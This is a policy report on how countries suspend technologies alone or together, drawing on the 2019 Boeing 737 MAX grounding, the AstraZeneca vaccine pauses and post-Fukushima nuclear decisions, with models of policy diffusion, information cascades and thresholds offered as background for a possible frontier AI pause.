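# When countries suspend a technology alone or together: aircraft, vaccines, reactors and the prospect of an AI pause

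## Who can suspend an aircraft, a vaccine or a reactor, and how one country's decision reaches another

A regulator suspends a technology when it temporarily withdraws permission to use something that it or another authority had approved. Aviation authorities ground an aircraft type, health authorities stop giving a vaccine, and governments or nuclear regulators order reactors to shut down. An accident or a series of reports of harm usually prompts the decision, and officials often have to make it before anyone knows the cause. Because many countries use the same aircraft, vaccines and reactor designs, dozens of authorities may have to respond to the same accident or reports in the same week, and they often disagree about what to do.

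Three episodes show the problem a country faces when it suspends a technology that others keep using: the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes, the suspensions of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 after reports of blood clots, and the nuclear decisions that followed the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan. A country that wanted to pause work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would face a similar problem if other countries carried on.

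In this report, a unilateral suspension is a halt that one country's authorities order without waiting for other countries or a joint body. In a coordinated suspension, several countries halt together or follow an authority they have agreed to rely on. The first mover is the country that suspends first, and a holdout is a country that keeps using the technology after many others have suspended it. A cascade is a run of suspensions in which each one makes the next more likely. Fracture occurs when only some countries suspend, or when countries resume at different times and on different terms. A moratorium is a halt that a government declares for a set period or until a review is finished. These can overlap. For example, a cascade of unilateral suspensions may end with every country stopped, and fracture may still follow when they resume.

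### Who holds the power to suspend

Aviation has the most elaborate rules, starting with the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, which also set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Article 1 recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and Article 6 requires a scheduled international service to have permission from every state it enters. But Article 33 obliges states to recognise the airworthiness certificate another state has issued for an aircraft on its own register, as long as the requirements for that certificate meet the international minimum.

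Each certificate depends on an approval of the aircraft's design. The certifying regulator is the authority that gave this approval, and other countries normally rely on its judgment. For Boeing it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of the United States; its counterparts are the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). Once an aircraft is in service, the state that approved the design is responsible for the mandatory safety information about it, as a working paper for the ICAO Assembly restates. The state that registered the aircraft is responsible for its continuing airworthiness, according to an ICAO circular on airworthiness (ICAO, 2011). *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*, by the training company Sofema Online, explains that the state of registry must either adopt the design state's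 information directly or assess it and take appropriate action.

A country can therefore ground its own airlines' aircraft without waiting for the certifying regulator. Its power over foreign aircraft is less clear. When several regulators barred every 737 MAX from their airspace in 2019 before the FAA had grounded it, the bans appeared to contradict Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, according to FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition*. Article 9(b) may permit such bans. It lets a state temporarily prohibit flying over all or part of its territory with immediate effect, in exceptional circumstances or in the interest of public safety, as long as it treats the aircraft of all other states alike. Whether this lets a state close its airspace to a single model is open to argument, but the condition concerns nationality, and a ban on a model applies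 to aircraft of every nationality.

A full grounding has two parts because home and foreign airlines fall under different legal powers. In 2019 EASA issued two directives. An airworthiness directive suspended the two MAX models in Europe, and *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019) barred foreign operators from flying them commercially into, within or out of the EU. The FAA put both parts into one emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), which barred US airlines from flying the aircraft anywhere and barred everyone from flying it in US territory. The order relied on a statute that lets the agency's head issue orders that take effect immediately in an air safety emergency.

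By custom, national regulators usually coordinated worldwide when grounding and clearing aircraft, with the certifying regulator or the manufacturer's home authority in the lead, according to *Aviation safety regulators may diverge over Boeing 737 MAX's return* by CAPA, an aviation research firm. CAPA calls this a gentlemen's agreement and says that the CAAC broke it in 2019 by grounding the MAX two days before the FAA did. Such an agreement is a weak basis for coordination because a government can depart from it without anyone's permission, though it loses some goodwill and some of the expertise it gets from other regulators.

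In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses a vaccine for the whole Union, and the European Commission then authorises it for every member state. But each government runs its own vaccination programme and decides whom to vaccinate and with which product. EU medicines law also allows a state to suspend a centrally authorised medicine on its own territory when it must act urgently to protect health. An authorisation can therefore remain valid in a country where nobody is receiving the vaccine. This happened in March 2021, when the EMA's safety committee judged that the benefits of AstraZeneca's vaccine outweighed its risks, while Denmark, Italy and others had stopped giving it (Oakes, 2021, *EMA offers reassurance on AZ vaccine, while some European authorities pause*). A country can also suspend a single batch rather than the whole product. Austria did this with a batch of a million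 doses that had gone to 17 EU countries, and four of those countries did the same.

National authorities license each nuclear reactor, and the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety makes each state responsible for the safety of the plants under its jurisdiction. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes standards and organises reviews by foreign experts, but neither it nor any other international body can order a shutdown. A neighbouring country that fears an accident across the border can protest, but it has almost no regulatory power over the plant. After the Fukushima accident, European countries ran stress tests that reassessed their plants to a shared specification, but each government decided what to do with the results.

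Despite these differences, in all three fields a single country can suspend a technology on its own authority, and no outside body can readily make that country resume its use. The EMA can recommend that the Commission suspend a vaccine's authorisation throughout the EU, but a favourable EMA opinion does not oblige a health ministry to resume injections. Other states may keep an aircraft out of their airspace even after the FAA declares it safe to fly.

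### Four routes from one decision to the next

*Policy diffusion* is political scientists' term for the process by which one government's decision changes the chance that another will make the same decision. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opens a set of studies on the spread of markets and democracy, contrasts diffusion with governments deciding independently. Independent decisions can look very much like diffusion after a common shock, an event or piece of evidence that reaches all countries at once, because governments can respond in the same way without copying one another. A plane crash on the evening news could be such a shock.

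Simmons and colleagues name coercion, competition, learning and emulation as the mechanisms by which policies spread between countries. The list is now standard, although Blatter, Portmann and Rausis criticise it as patchy in *Theorizing policy diffusion* (2021). It was also built for reforms that spread over decades. For suspensions, which spread over days, a slightly different list is more useful: learning, fear of blame, economic competition, and direct legal or physical effect.

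Learning is the most respectable of the four ways one country's decision can reach another. A regulator that grounds an aircraft may have seen flight data that others lack, so its decision is evidence of danger even if it publishes nothing. Regulators often do publish their reasons. A week after its own grounding order, the FAA (2019) notified other aviation authorities that investigations had found similarities between the two MAX crashes. In the formal version of learning that Simmons and colleagues describe, officials start with a belief about how likely each explanation is and revise it as new data arrive. This procedure does not guarantee that they reach the truth. Officials also do not collect all the data they could. They tend to rely on the most readily available examples, which in an emergency are likely to be recent and heavily publicized.

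Fear of blame can lead a regulator to copy a suspension without changing its own view of the hazard. If it keeps a vaccine in use after its neighbours have stopped and a patient then dies, it must explain why it was less cautious than everyone else. If it suspends needlessly along with its neighbours, they share the mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) cites earlier research on a similar motive in business, where a manager copies the previous manager's choice to protect a reputation for ability. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes learning, which focuses on the policy, from imitation, which focuses on the government that adopted it. It illustrates learning with a child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and imitation with a child who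 jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Fear of blame is closer to imitation, because the regulator is watching what its peers do, and what they know about the hazard may hardly matter.

Economic competition mostly discourages suspension. Shipan and Volden expect a government to avoid a policy that will hurt its economy if its neighbours lack it, and to favour one that brings greater economic benefits when neighbours share it. A country that suspends alone is harmed through leakage, in which the halted activity, or its risks and profits, moves to places that did not halt it. An airline with grounded jets loses passengers to one whose jets still fly, and a country that closes reactors may import power from reactors next door. Simmons and colleagues describe how strict regulation can survive while all competing jurisdictions keep it, then give way after one of them drops it.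 By the same logic, a suspension would be fragile near its end, since the first country to resume gains at the expense of those still waiting. Simmons and colleagues add that competition matters only where the policy affects trade or investment, and soon enough for politicians to care. By that test, it should matter a lot in aviation and very little in a vaccination campaign, where a country wins no customers from its neighbours by carrying on.

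One country's suspension can also affect others directly, without persuasion or rivalry. Simmons and colleagues borrow the term "go-it-alone power" from the political scientist Lloyd Gruber for cases in which a large country's decision changes the situation of others so much that they have little choice but to follow. Gruber's example is Mexico, which liberalised its trade after the United States and Canada formed a free trade area. Closed airspace has a similar effect. An airline whose own regulator still approves an aircraft cannot fly it to or over a country that has banned it, and each further closure makes the approval at home less useful. The size of the effect depends on geography and on which countries impose the ban. An EU-wide ban rules out a large share of long-haul routes, but an airline with many domestic routes can keep using the aircraft on those. A ban in a big export market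 also hurts the manufacturer, whatever its own government thinks. Because reactors stay where they are built, shutting them down in one country has little comparable effect on plants in another.

Some evidence suggests that several such routes can operate at once. Shipan and Volden followed three types of antismoking policy through the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and found signs of learning, competition, imitation and coercion. Imitation faded soonest. Larger cities learned from others more readily, worried less about losing business and imitated less. These findings are only a loose guide to regulators, though small authorities that employ few engineers or epidemiologists might similarly be expected to lean on large ones. Shipan and Volden could not directly observe whether a city had judged a policy to be working, so they measured its opportunity to learn by how widely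 other cities in the state had adopted the policy. They defend this measure on the ground that the antismoking laws eventually proved successful. A regulator deciding three days after a crash has no such record, so it can count other countries' suspensions but cannot yet tell whether any of them was right.

### When followers add no evidence

The number of suspensions is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence because the later ones may be part of an information cascade. This term is narrower than "cascade" as defined above. Bikhchandani and colleagues use it for the point at which someone who has watched earlier decisions does best to follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

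Their basic model applies easily to regulators deciding in a fixed order whether to suspend an aircraft. At the outset, the chance of a dangerous defect is 50%. Each regulator privately examines some evidence, which points to the right decision with probability *p*, and sees what earlier regulators decided but not what they found. Wrongly suspending the aircraft is as bad as wrongly letting it fly, and a regulator tosses a coin if its information is evenly balanced.

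Let *p* be 0.7. The first regulator follows its own evidence, so its decision reveals what that evidence was. Suppose it suspends. If the second regulator's evidence also points to a defect, it suspends too; if the evidence points the other way, the two findings cancel and the regulator decides by coin toss. Now suppose that both have suspended and the third regulator's evidence suggests that the aircraft is safe. The first suspension certainly reflected a finding of danger and the second probably did. Combined with the third regulator's own finding, they put the probability of a defect at about 57%, so it suspends. It would have suspended whichever way its evidence pointed, so the fourth regulator learns nothing from its decision and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of every later regulator, so ten suspensions may contain no more evidence than two.

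This happens fast. With *p* at 0.7 there is a 79% chance that a cascade, toward suspending or toward carrying on, has begun after only two decisions. It can easily be the wrong one. For a long line of regulators, the probability of settling on the correct choice in the formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues is

*p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²),

which comes to about 75%. A single regulator working alone would be right 70% of the time, so the whole procession adds five percentage points. If ten regulators instead put their findings on one table and followed the majority, they would be right about 90% of the time. That gap is a fair measure of what coordination could offer, at least when each regulator really does have something different to contribute.

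The model's least realistic assumption here is that wrongly suspending and wrongly failing to suspend are equally bad. Most safety regulators would rather ground a safe aircraft than leave a dangerous one flying. If regulators will suspend at, say, a 40% chance of a defect, one suspension is enough to make the second regulator suspend despite its own reassuring evidence, so the cascade starts a step earlier.

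A modest piece of new public evidence can also reverse a cascade of this kind, because everyone in the line knows, or could work out, that the agreement rests on very little. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast people who see only each other's actions with people who see each other's signals. When signals are visible, contrary findings keep accumulating even while everyone is doing the same thing, and enough of them will eventually change the behaviour. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of three decades of such research, concludes that learning by watching others can pool information efficiently or block learning altogether.

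Real regulators fall somewhere between the two cases because they give reasons, though these do not always contain new facts. In its order to foreign operators of the MAX, EASA cited two earlier FAA documents and said that similar causes could not be excluded for the two crashes, but presented no accident data of its own. This was a defensible reason for caution. However, an authority in another country that treated the order as new evidence of a defect would have counted some of the same information twice.

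### Ten regulators and their thresholds

Information cascades concern beliefs, but a simpler model covers all four routes using only the number of others who must act before a given regulator will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) developed this model with riots as the main illustration. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of the group who must join before that person does, the point at which the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. Joining a riot becomes safer as the crowd grows because each rioter is less likely to be arrested. Similarly, as more regulators suspend a technology, suspending it becomes easier to defend and holding out becomes harder.

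If ten regulators have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a threshold is the number of others that must suspend first, all ten will suspend. The regulator with threshold 0 suspends because of the accident alone. That is enough for the regulator with threshold 1, those two suspensions are enough for the regulator with threshold 2, and so on. If the second regulator's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the rest are unchanged, only the first regulator suspends, because none of the others will act after a single suspension.

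Granovetter writes the rule as *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the proportion who have acted by step *t* and *F*(*r*) is the proportion whose thresholds are at or below *r*. With ten regulators, counts are easier to use than proportions. Suspensions stop spreading at the first point where the number of regulators willing to suspend is no larger than the number that have already done so.

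| Already suspended | Willing to suspend, thresholds 0 to 9 | Willing to suspend, second threshold raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

The two groups are almost identical. Their average thresholds are 4.5 and 4.6, and a survey of the regulators' attitudes would find little difference between them. Granovetter concludes that inferring individual dispositions from a collective outcome is risky. We can't conclude from a worldwide grounding that every regulator thought the aircraft dangerous, or from a lone suspension that the other nine were confident in it.

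The second suspension can matter as much as the first. In the altered group, the process stops at one suspension. But if any other regulator suspends for its own reasons, perhaps because a domestic airline has reported a fault or an election is near, three regulators are then willing, as the row for two suspensions shows, and the suspensions continue to ten.

Such sensitive results deserve some suspicion. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a small amount of randomness to individual behaviour in Granovetter's model makes the outcome less sensitive to slight changes in the thresholds. Regulators who occasionally act a little early or late would fill gaps like the one in the example. The simple version of the model also counts every suspension equally, although an FAA decision about a Boeing aircraft surely influences other authorities more than a decision by a country that operates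 none. It assumes that nobody leaves the riot after joining, so it can describe how suspensions spread but not how they end.

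## The Boeing 737 MAX: grounded country by country in 2019, cleared country by country from 2020

Nearly every Boeing 737 MAX worldwide stopped flying within four days of the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Countries grounded the aircraft one after another, without an order from any joint body. The FAA, which had certified the plane, was among the last large authorities to act. Countries also cleared it to fly again one by one, over more than a year starting in November 2020. The spread of the groundings fits Granovetter's threshold model fairly well, in which each actor moves once enough others have.

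### Two crashes and one piece of software

The FAA approved the first MAX model in March 2017 as a variant of the older 737. Its engines were larger and sat further forward on the wing than the previous generation's, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, it could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing, with the FAA's approval, left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

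Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in this way on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed less than five months later, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed 157.

Between the two crashes, the FAA decided not to ground the MAX. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to counter unwanted movements of the tail, and it expected Boeing to correct the software by July 2019. In December, FAA engineers used the agency's standard risk method to estimate that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft before the second crash, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on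 Transportation and Infrastructure.

The estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years assumed decades of flying without a repair, which nobody intended. It works out to one crash every two years, so an official might have thought that a few months' wait was tolerable if pilots followed the directive in the meantime. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA later in 2019, defended the decision along these lines, telling Congress that the agency had considered the directive sufficient, as Aerospace America reported. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. A single early crash could be bad luck, so it is hard to say how far this one discredits the number, but the method was not strong. The Columbian reported that a review by the US National Academies criticised the FAA for using subjective judgments in place of data.

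It is also unclear who had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's investigators that he was unfamiliar with its details, and the FAA declined to tell the committee which senior officials knew of it. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues were still describing the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

### Four days in March

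Flight 302 crashed at 8:44 a.m. local time on Sunday 10 March. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its four remaining MAX aircraft the same day.

On Monday China's CAAC became the first regulator to act, giving Chinese airlines until 6 p.m. Beijing time to stop using the MAX. It noted that two newly delivered jets of the same model had crashed soon after take-off. The order grounded 96 aircraft, about a quarter of all the MAXs Boeing had delivered. Indonesia, the home of Lion Air, followed nine hours later and grounded 11, and Mongolia grounded its only one. The FAA instead notified foreign regulators that the MAX remained airworthy. It acknowledged that people were comparing the two crashes but said it had received no data on which to draw conclusions or act.

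About 25 more authorities acted on Tuesday, starting in Asia and Australia. The United Kingdom closed its airspace to the MAX in the early afternoon, and Ireland, France, Germany and others did the same before EASA, Europe's joint regulator, published its own directives that evening. EASA's ban took effect at 19:00 GMT. Two Turkish Airlines jets bound for Britain returned to Turkey, and a Norwegian jet bound for Israel returned to Stockholm.

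At 6:10 p.m. in Washington, about three hours after the EASA ban began, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review gave no basis for grounding the plane and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify doing so.

Canada was standing by the FAA. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, had told reporters that he would board a MAX "without hesitation", according to the National Observer. By Tuesday night, his officials had counted 21 countries that had grounded the jets. Izri and Boutilier (2024) found in internal documents that the officials were drafting three speeches for him, one closing Canadian airspace to the MAX, one declaring the aircraft safe, and one letting it fly under certain conditions. That same day, Aaron McCrorie, the official in charge of safety at Transport Canada, had written to colleagues that they needed facts before they could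 act and did not have any.

Global News' *Canada grounded Boeing MAX-8s after chance encounter led to new data* reports that two employees of Canada's air navigation company learned by chance, at a conference in Europe, that Aireon, a US company that tracks aircraft by satellite, had data on the Ethiopian flight. They put Aireon's vice president in touch with Transport Canada. The data reached Ottawa at about 6 a.m. on Wednesday, and by 6:48 an official was circulating tracks of the two flights with the comment that they had some similarities. Garneau announced the ban just before noon, according to Wings Magazine's *Transport Canada issues safety notice to suspend 737 MAX in Canadian airspace* (2019). Wingrove (2019) had reported it by 12:08 p.m. in *Canada Grounds Boeing 737 Max as FAA Loses One of Last Allies*.

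At 3 p.m., about three hours after Garneau spoke, the FAA announced that it was grounding the MAX too. President Trump had already told reporters at the White House about the grounding. Around 30 of the jets were in the air over the United States, and the FAA let them finish their flights.

A published list of airline groundings, with each airline's fleet size, shows how quickly these suspensions took the aircraft out of service.

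| End of | Aircraft stopped | Share of 393 | Largest additions that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 4 | 1% | Ethiopian Airlines, 4 |
| 11 March | 133 | 34% | Chinese airlines, 97; Indonesian airlines, 11 |
| 12 March | 253 | 64% | Norwegian, 18; Flydubai, 15; TUI, 15; Turkish Airlines, 14 |
| 13 March | 385 | 98% | US airlines, 72; Canadian airlines, 37 |

These figures are approximate, because the list includes six more aircraft than the official fleet of 387. They also mix ordered and voluntary groundings. Of the 133 aircraft grounded by Monday night, 24 belonged to airlines such as Gol in Brazil and Aerolíneas Argentinas, whose regulators had not yet acted. On Wednesday morning, 140 aircraft had not yet been grounded, 109 of them belonging to airlines in the United States and Canada.

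The FAA was the last of the big regulators to ground the MAX, though it is often described as the last in the world. Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, writes that every other country had done so first, but Japan, Russia and Taiwan closed their airspace only on 14 March, after the FAA had acted. Taiwan's authority noted that the American order would affect every operator, so at least one small regulator was apparently still following the FAA's lead.

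### What the followers knew

Two or three authorities acted on Monday and about 25 on Tuesday. The crash alone could explain some of this increase, since everyone learned of it on the same Sunday and some ministries take two days to issue an order. But investigators released no new findings between Monday and Tuesday. The main public change was that more countries had stopped flying the aircraft.

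Bahrami's testimony suggests that many regulators were following politicians rather than engineers. As governments grounded the jet, his foreign counterparts phoned him to apologise, saying, in his words, "minister asked us to ground the fleet, and we have to do it", according to Bloomberg News' *'We're Going to Ground the Plane'* (2020). When he asked what data they had, they offered nothing. Elwell told senators much the same two weeks after the grounding, according to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023). He said that several countries, after grounding the aircraft, had asked the FAA what data it had and what conditions it would suggest for letting them fly again.

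This looks like fear of blame, and perhaps an information cascade. But both witnesses had an interest in describing it that way, because the FAA looked better if everyone else had panicked. There is also some evidence that EASA knew more than the witnesses suggested. The Canadians at the European conference had heard that the EU acted on Aireon's satellite data. EASA's own list of reasons included similarities with the Lion Air data, its lack of direct access to the investigation, and how unusual it was for a new aircraft type to crash twice in under six months. The conference story is second-hand, but if it is true, Elwell was wrong to tell the senators that the United States and Canada were the first countries to ground the aircraft "with data".

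The British authority said that it did not have enough information from the flight recorder and was therefore stopping flights as a precaution. The FAA lacked the same information but let the aircraft keep flying. The two regulators disagreed less about the aircraft than about what a regulator should do while it waits for that information.

### Evidence or pressure?

On Tuesday evening the FAA saw no basis for grounding the plane, but by Wednesday afternoon it had ordered a grounding. Its officials say new evidence changed their minds. Many critics suspect the agency gave in to pressure, since by then it was almost alone in still letting the plane fly.

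According to Bahrami, Elizabeth Pasztor, a Boeing vice president responsible for safety, called him urgently on Wednesday morning. Boeing overlaid the paths of the two flights on a screen and explained how similar they were. Its investigator in Ethiopia had also found a part from the flap controls in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS works only when the flaps are up. Bahrami ended the call, walked to Elwell's office and recommended grounding the fleet. Elwell agreed. The evidence therefore came from the manufacturer, which had the most to lose from a grounding and whose chief executive had assured Trump by telephone that the aircraft was safe.

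Canada's reversal is the best check on this account. Officials in Ottawa had a different minister and different airlines to consider, and they did not expect journalists to read their emails. Like the FAA, they saw no reason to act on Tuesday, then changed their minds on Wednesday morning after looking at the satellite track. Transport Canada gave a parliamentary committee the same explanation a year later, according to the House of Commons of Canada (2020). If pressure alone had moved both regulators, their reversals within hours of seeing the same kind of data would be a coincidence.

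However, Aireon had delivered its data to the FAA on Monday, as PaxEx.Aero (2019) reported on the day of the groundings, so the agency held the crucial evidence for two days before it acted. Elwell said the first version was unreliable and his staff could not turn it into a flight path. Aireon refined the data on Tuesday night with help from Boeing and the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigation agency. The version that reached Ottawa early on Wednesday may already have been the refined one.

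The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reviewed the FAA's emails from those four days and in 2023 largely backed this explanation. The FAA had struggled to interpret the raw data, which were too coarse to compare with the more detailed record from Lion Air, according to the passage quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. Officials had also received information about the aircraft's configuration suggesting that MCAS might not have been involved. That information may have been an early report that the flaps were extended, which the part found at the crash site would then have contradicted. This is a guess, but it would explain why one piece of wreckage mattered so much on Wednesday.

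However, the inspector general also found that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office, which oversaw Boeing, recommended grounding the plane during the investigation because the two accidents looked similar to them. One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what the FAA's guidelines allow. An official said this analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, NBC San Diego reported. The engineer never finished the analysis and managers never reviewed it, because they lacked detailed flight data. Managers in Seattle and Washington chose to wait for that data rather than ground the plane.

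Some people inside the FAA thought, on the evidence of the first days, that the aircraft should be grounded, and others did not. Their disagreement makes it harder to argue that the data alone settled the matter. Even on Wednesday, the new evidence fell well short of proof. Garneau called the similarities "not conclusive", and Elwell told the senators only that the flights were very possibly linked.

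The FAA in particular still had reason to take a possible link seriously, even without foreign pressure. Since November it had relied on its emergency directive to keep the aircraft safe until Boeing delivered new software. If MCAS had also brought down the Ethiopian jet, the directive had failed within four months.

Pressure came from both sides. Senators from both parties and flight attendants' unions had called for a grounding. Closures abroad were shutting US airlines out of more routes by the hour, although they could have kept flying the aircraft at home. Boeing pressed against a grounding until Wednesday morning. Trump made his announcement before the FAA made its own, which looks like political intervention. Bahrami says that he had made his recommendation and Elwell had agreed to it earlier that day, but only their word supports that order of events.

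The evidence from the crashes explains the timing of the FAA's grounding better than pressure from other countries does. Pressure may have made officials readier to act on a resemblance between the two crashes, but it can hardly have brought the grounding forward by more than about a week. French investigators received the flight recorders on 14 March, and on 17 March Ethiopia's transport minister said that the data showed a clear similarity with the Lion Air flight. The FAA would very probably have grounded the aircraft after that, even if no other country had.

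### Was the FAA wrong to wait?

Elwell defended the delay by arguing that a regulator that grounds an aircraft for a defined reason knows what must change before the aircraft can fly again, while one that grounds first and looks for a reason later does not. Bahrami cited as a precedent the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people and revealed a safety problem on thousands of aircraft that the FAA did not ground.

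At the time of the grounding, the MAX was making about 8,600 flights a week, so it made at most about 160,000 flights in the 19 weeks between the accidents. Even at a pessimistic rate of one fatal crash per million flights for modern jets, the chance of an unrelated crash in that period was at most 15%. The FAA was right that the second crash could have been a coincidence. But it already knew of an unrepaired defect that it blamed for the first crash, and a second crash was far more likely if that defect was still dangerous.

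The risk of waiting can also be estimated. If the Seattle figure of a 25% chance of a crash in 60 days applied to the whole fleet and the risk was spread evenly, three days of normal flying carried about a 1.4% chance of another crash. The real figure was lower, since other countries had stopped about two-thirds of the aircraft by Tuesday night. A chance of around one in a hundred of killing another planeload of people is a lot to accept for a better-documented decision. Still, a reasonable official could have accepted a risk that small for three days, though surely not for two months.

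The FAA's case for waiting is therefore stronger than its reputation suggests, at least for March 2019. But it depended on the data arriving quickly, which nobody could promise on Sunday. The FAA also had no written procedure for deciding whether to ground a fleet. The inspector general concluded that the wait was consistent with the agency's normal processes but, as Wallace reported, called those processes outdated. The first of his seven recommendations, as listed by HSToday, was to document how the FAA makes such decisions.

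The decision in December 2018 is harder to defend, because the FAA was not missing a satellite track then. It knew what had gone wrong, had estimated the consequences of not fixing it, and trusted pilots to cope with a system that Boeing had only just told them about. Foreign regulators were still relying on the FAA, and none of them grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash either.

### Last to stop, first to resume

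The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had rewritten MCAS so that it compared two sensors, acted only once each time the nose rose too far, and could no longer overpower the pilots. The FAA also required wiring changes and simulator training for crews, and it checked the design changes itself, work it had often delegated to Boeing.

Elwell's argument did not hold up well over those 20 months. The FAA had grounded the aircraft for a definable reason, a suspected fault in MCAS, but fixing that fault was no longer enough to end the suspension, because engineers kept finding other problems once they opened up the design. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, and bundles of wires turned out to run too close together in about 12 places, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

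Other authorities did not simply follow the FAA back.

| Authority | Grounded | Cleared | Terms it added or set |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FAA) | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | The baseline: new software, rewiring, simulator training |
| Brazil | 13 March 2019 | 25 November 2020 | None of substance; adopted the FAA's directive |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | Option for pilots to silence a false stall warning; its own training requirements |
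| European Union (EASA) | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | The same option for pilots; a temporary ban on using the autopilot for some high-precision landings |
| India | 12 March 2019 | 26 August 2021 | Aircraft had to meet India's own requirements for return to service |
| China (CAAC) | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Approved design changes, adequate pilot training and clear findings on the causes of the crashes |

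The stall warning in the Canadian and European terms is a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. After a sensor failure it can keep shaking for the rest of the flight, which crews had found seriously distracting. Canada and EASA wanted pilots to be able to turn it off by pulling a circuit breaker, but the FAA did not include this in its own procedure. The disagreement was reasonable but minor. Engineers from the four authorities at the top of the table had worked on the review together for more than a year, and all four authorities accepted the same redesign of MCAS.

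Authorities cleared the aircraft in almost the reverse of the order in which they had grounded it. The three that grounded it on 13 March were the first to clear it, followed by two that had grounded it on 12 March, and then China. Indonesia, which had been second to ground the jet, cleared it at the end of December 2021. Six or seven authorities are too few to establish a rule, but one plausible explanation is that a regulator that grounds an aircraft on little evidence of danger will probably want a lot of evidence of safety before clearing it. The FAA wanted more evidence of danger than the others before grounding the aircraft and less evidence of safety before clearing it. Closeness to the FAA could also explain the pattern, since Canada and Brazil had long worked with it and China's relations with the United States were poor.

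China's case also shows how long the gap between permission and use can be. China Southern carried the first passengers on a Chinese MAX on 13 January 2023, more than 13 months after the CAAC cleared the aircraft and almost four years after the CAAC grounded it. The timing fits several explanations. Ethiopia had blamed MCAS in its final report on the crash, published three weeks before the flight. China had also just dropped the pandemic restrictions that kept much of its fleet idle, which was probably more important. The trade dispute with the United States may have played a part throughout.

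Because the MAX returned to service during the pandemic, it is a poor test of whether economic competition would make countries race to lift a suspension in a normal market. Countries took their time, and China cleared the aircraft a year after the United States did. For most of that year airlines had more aircraft than they needed, so an idle MAX cost them little and they had no great reason to hurry their regulators.

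The FAA grounded the 737 MAX two days after China's regulator issued the first order, but the two regulators cleared it more than 12 months apart. Each government needed only to be worried to ground the aircraft, but they had different ideas of what would satisfy them that it could fly again.

### How much deference the FAA lost

Before 2019, Transport Canada automatically accepted FAA certifications of aircraft such as the MAX under an agreement between the two countries. In April 2019, Garneau, who had expressed full confidence in the FAA a month earlier, announced that Canada would certify Boeing's software changes itself, even if the FAA had already approved them. EASA also insisted on its own review and sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft. The US inspector general, Calvin Scovel, told senators that confidence in the FAA as the "gold standard" of aviation safety had clearly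 been shaken. He also pointed out that foreign regulators had decided their job was to drive the risk to zero, while the FAA was looking for data.

The FAA's slow decision in March was only part of the reason for this. The way it had approved the aircraft did more harm. In 2019 the agency invited foreign regulators to examine its certification of the MAX. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, included the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities, among them EASA, the CAAC and Transport Canada. It reported in October that the FAA had received some information about MCAS, but in fragments that went to disconnected groups, so nobody could easily recognise what the system might do. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA because they assumed it understood the aircraft it certified, and nine of them had now helped to document that it had not understood the MAX.

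The panel is evidence that the FAA's standing had changed, because certifying regulators do not normally hand their files to a committee that includes their Chinese and European counterparts. But it also shows that the other regulators still preferred working with the FAA to acting without it. They accepted the redesign, took the FAA's directive as their starting point and argued about details.

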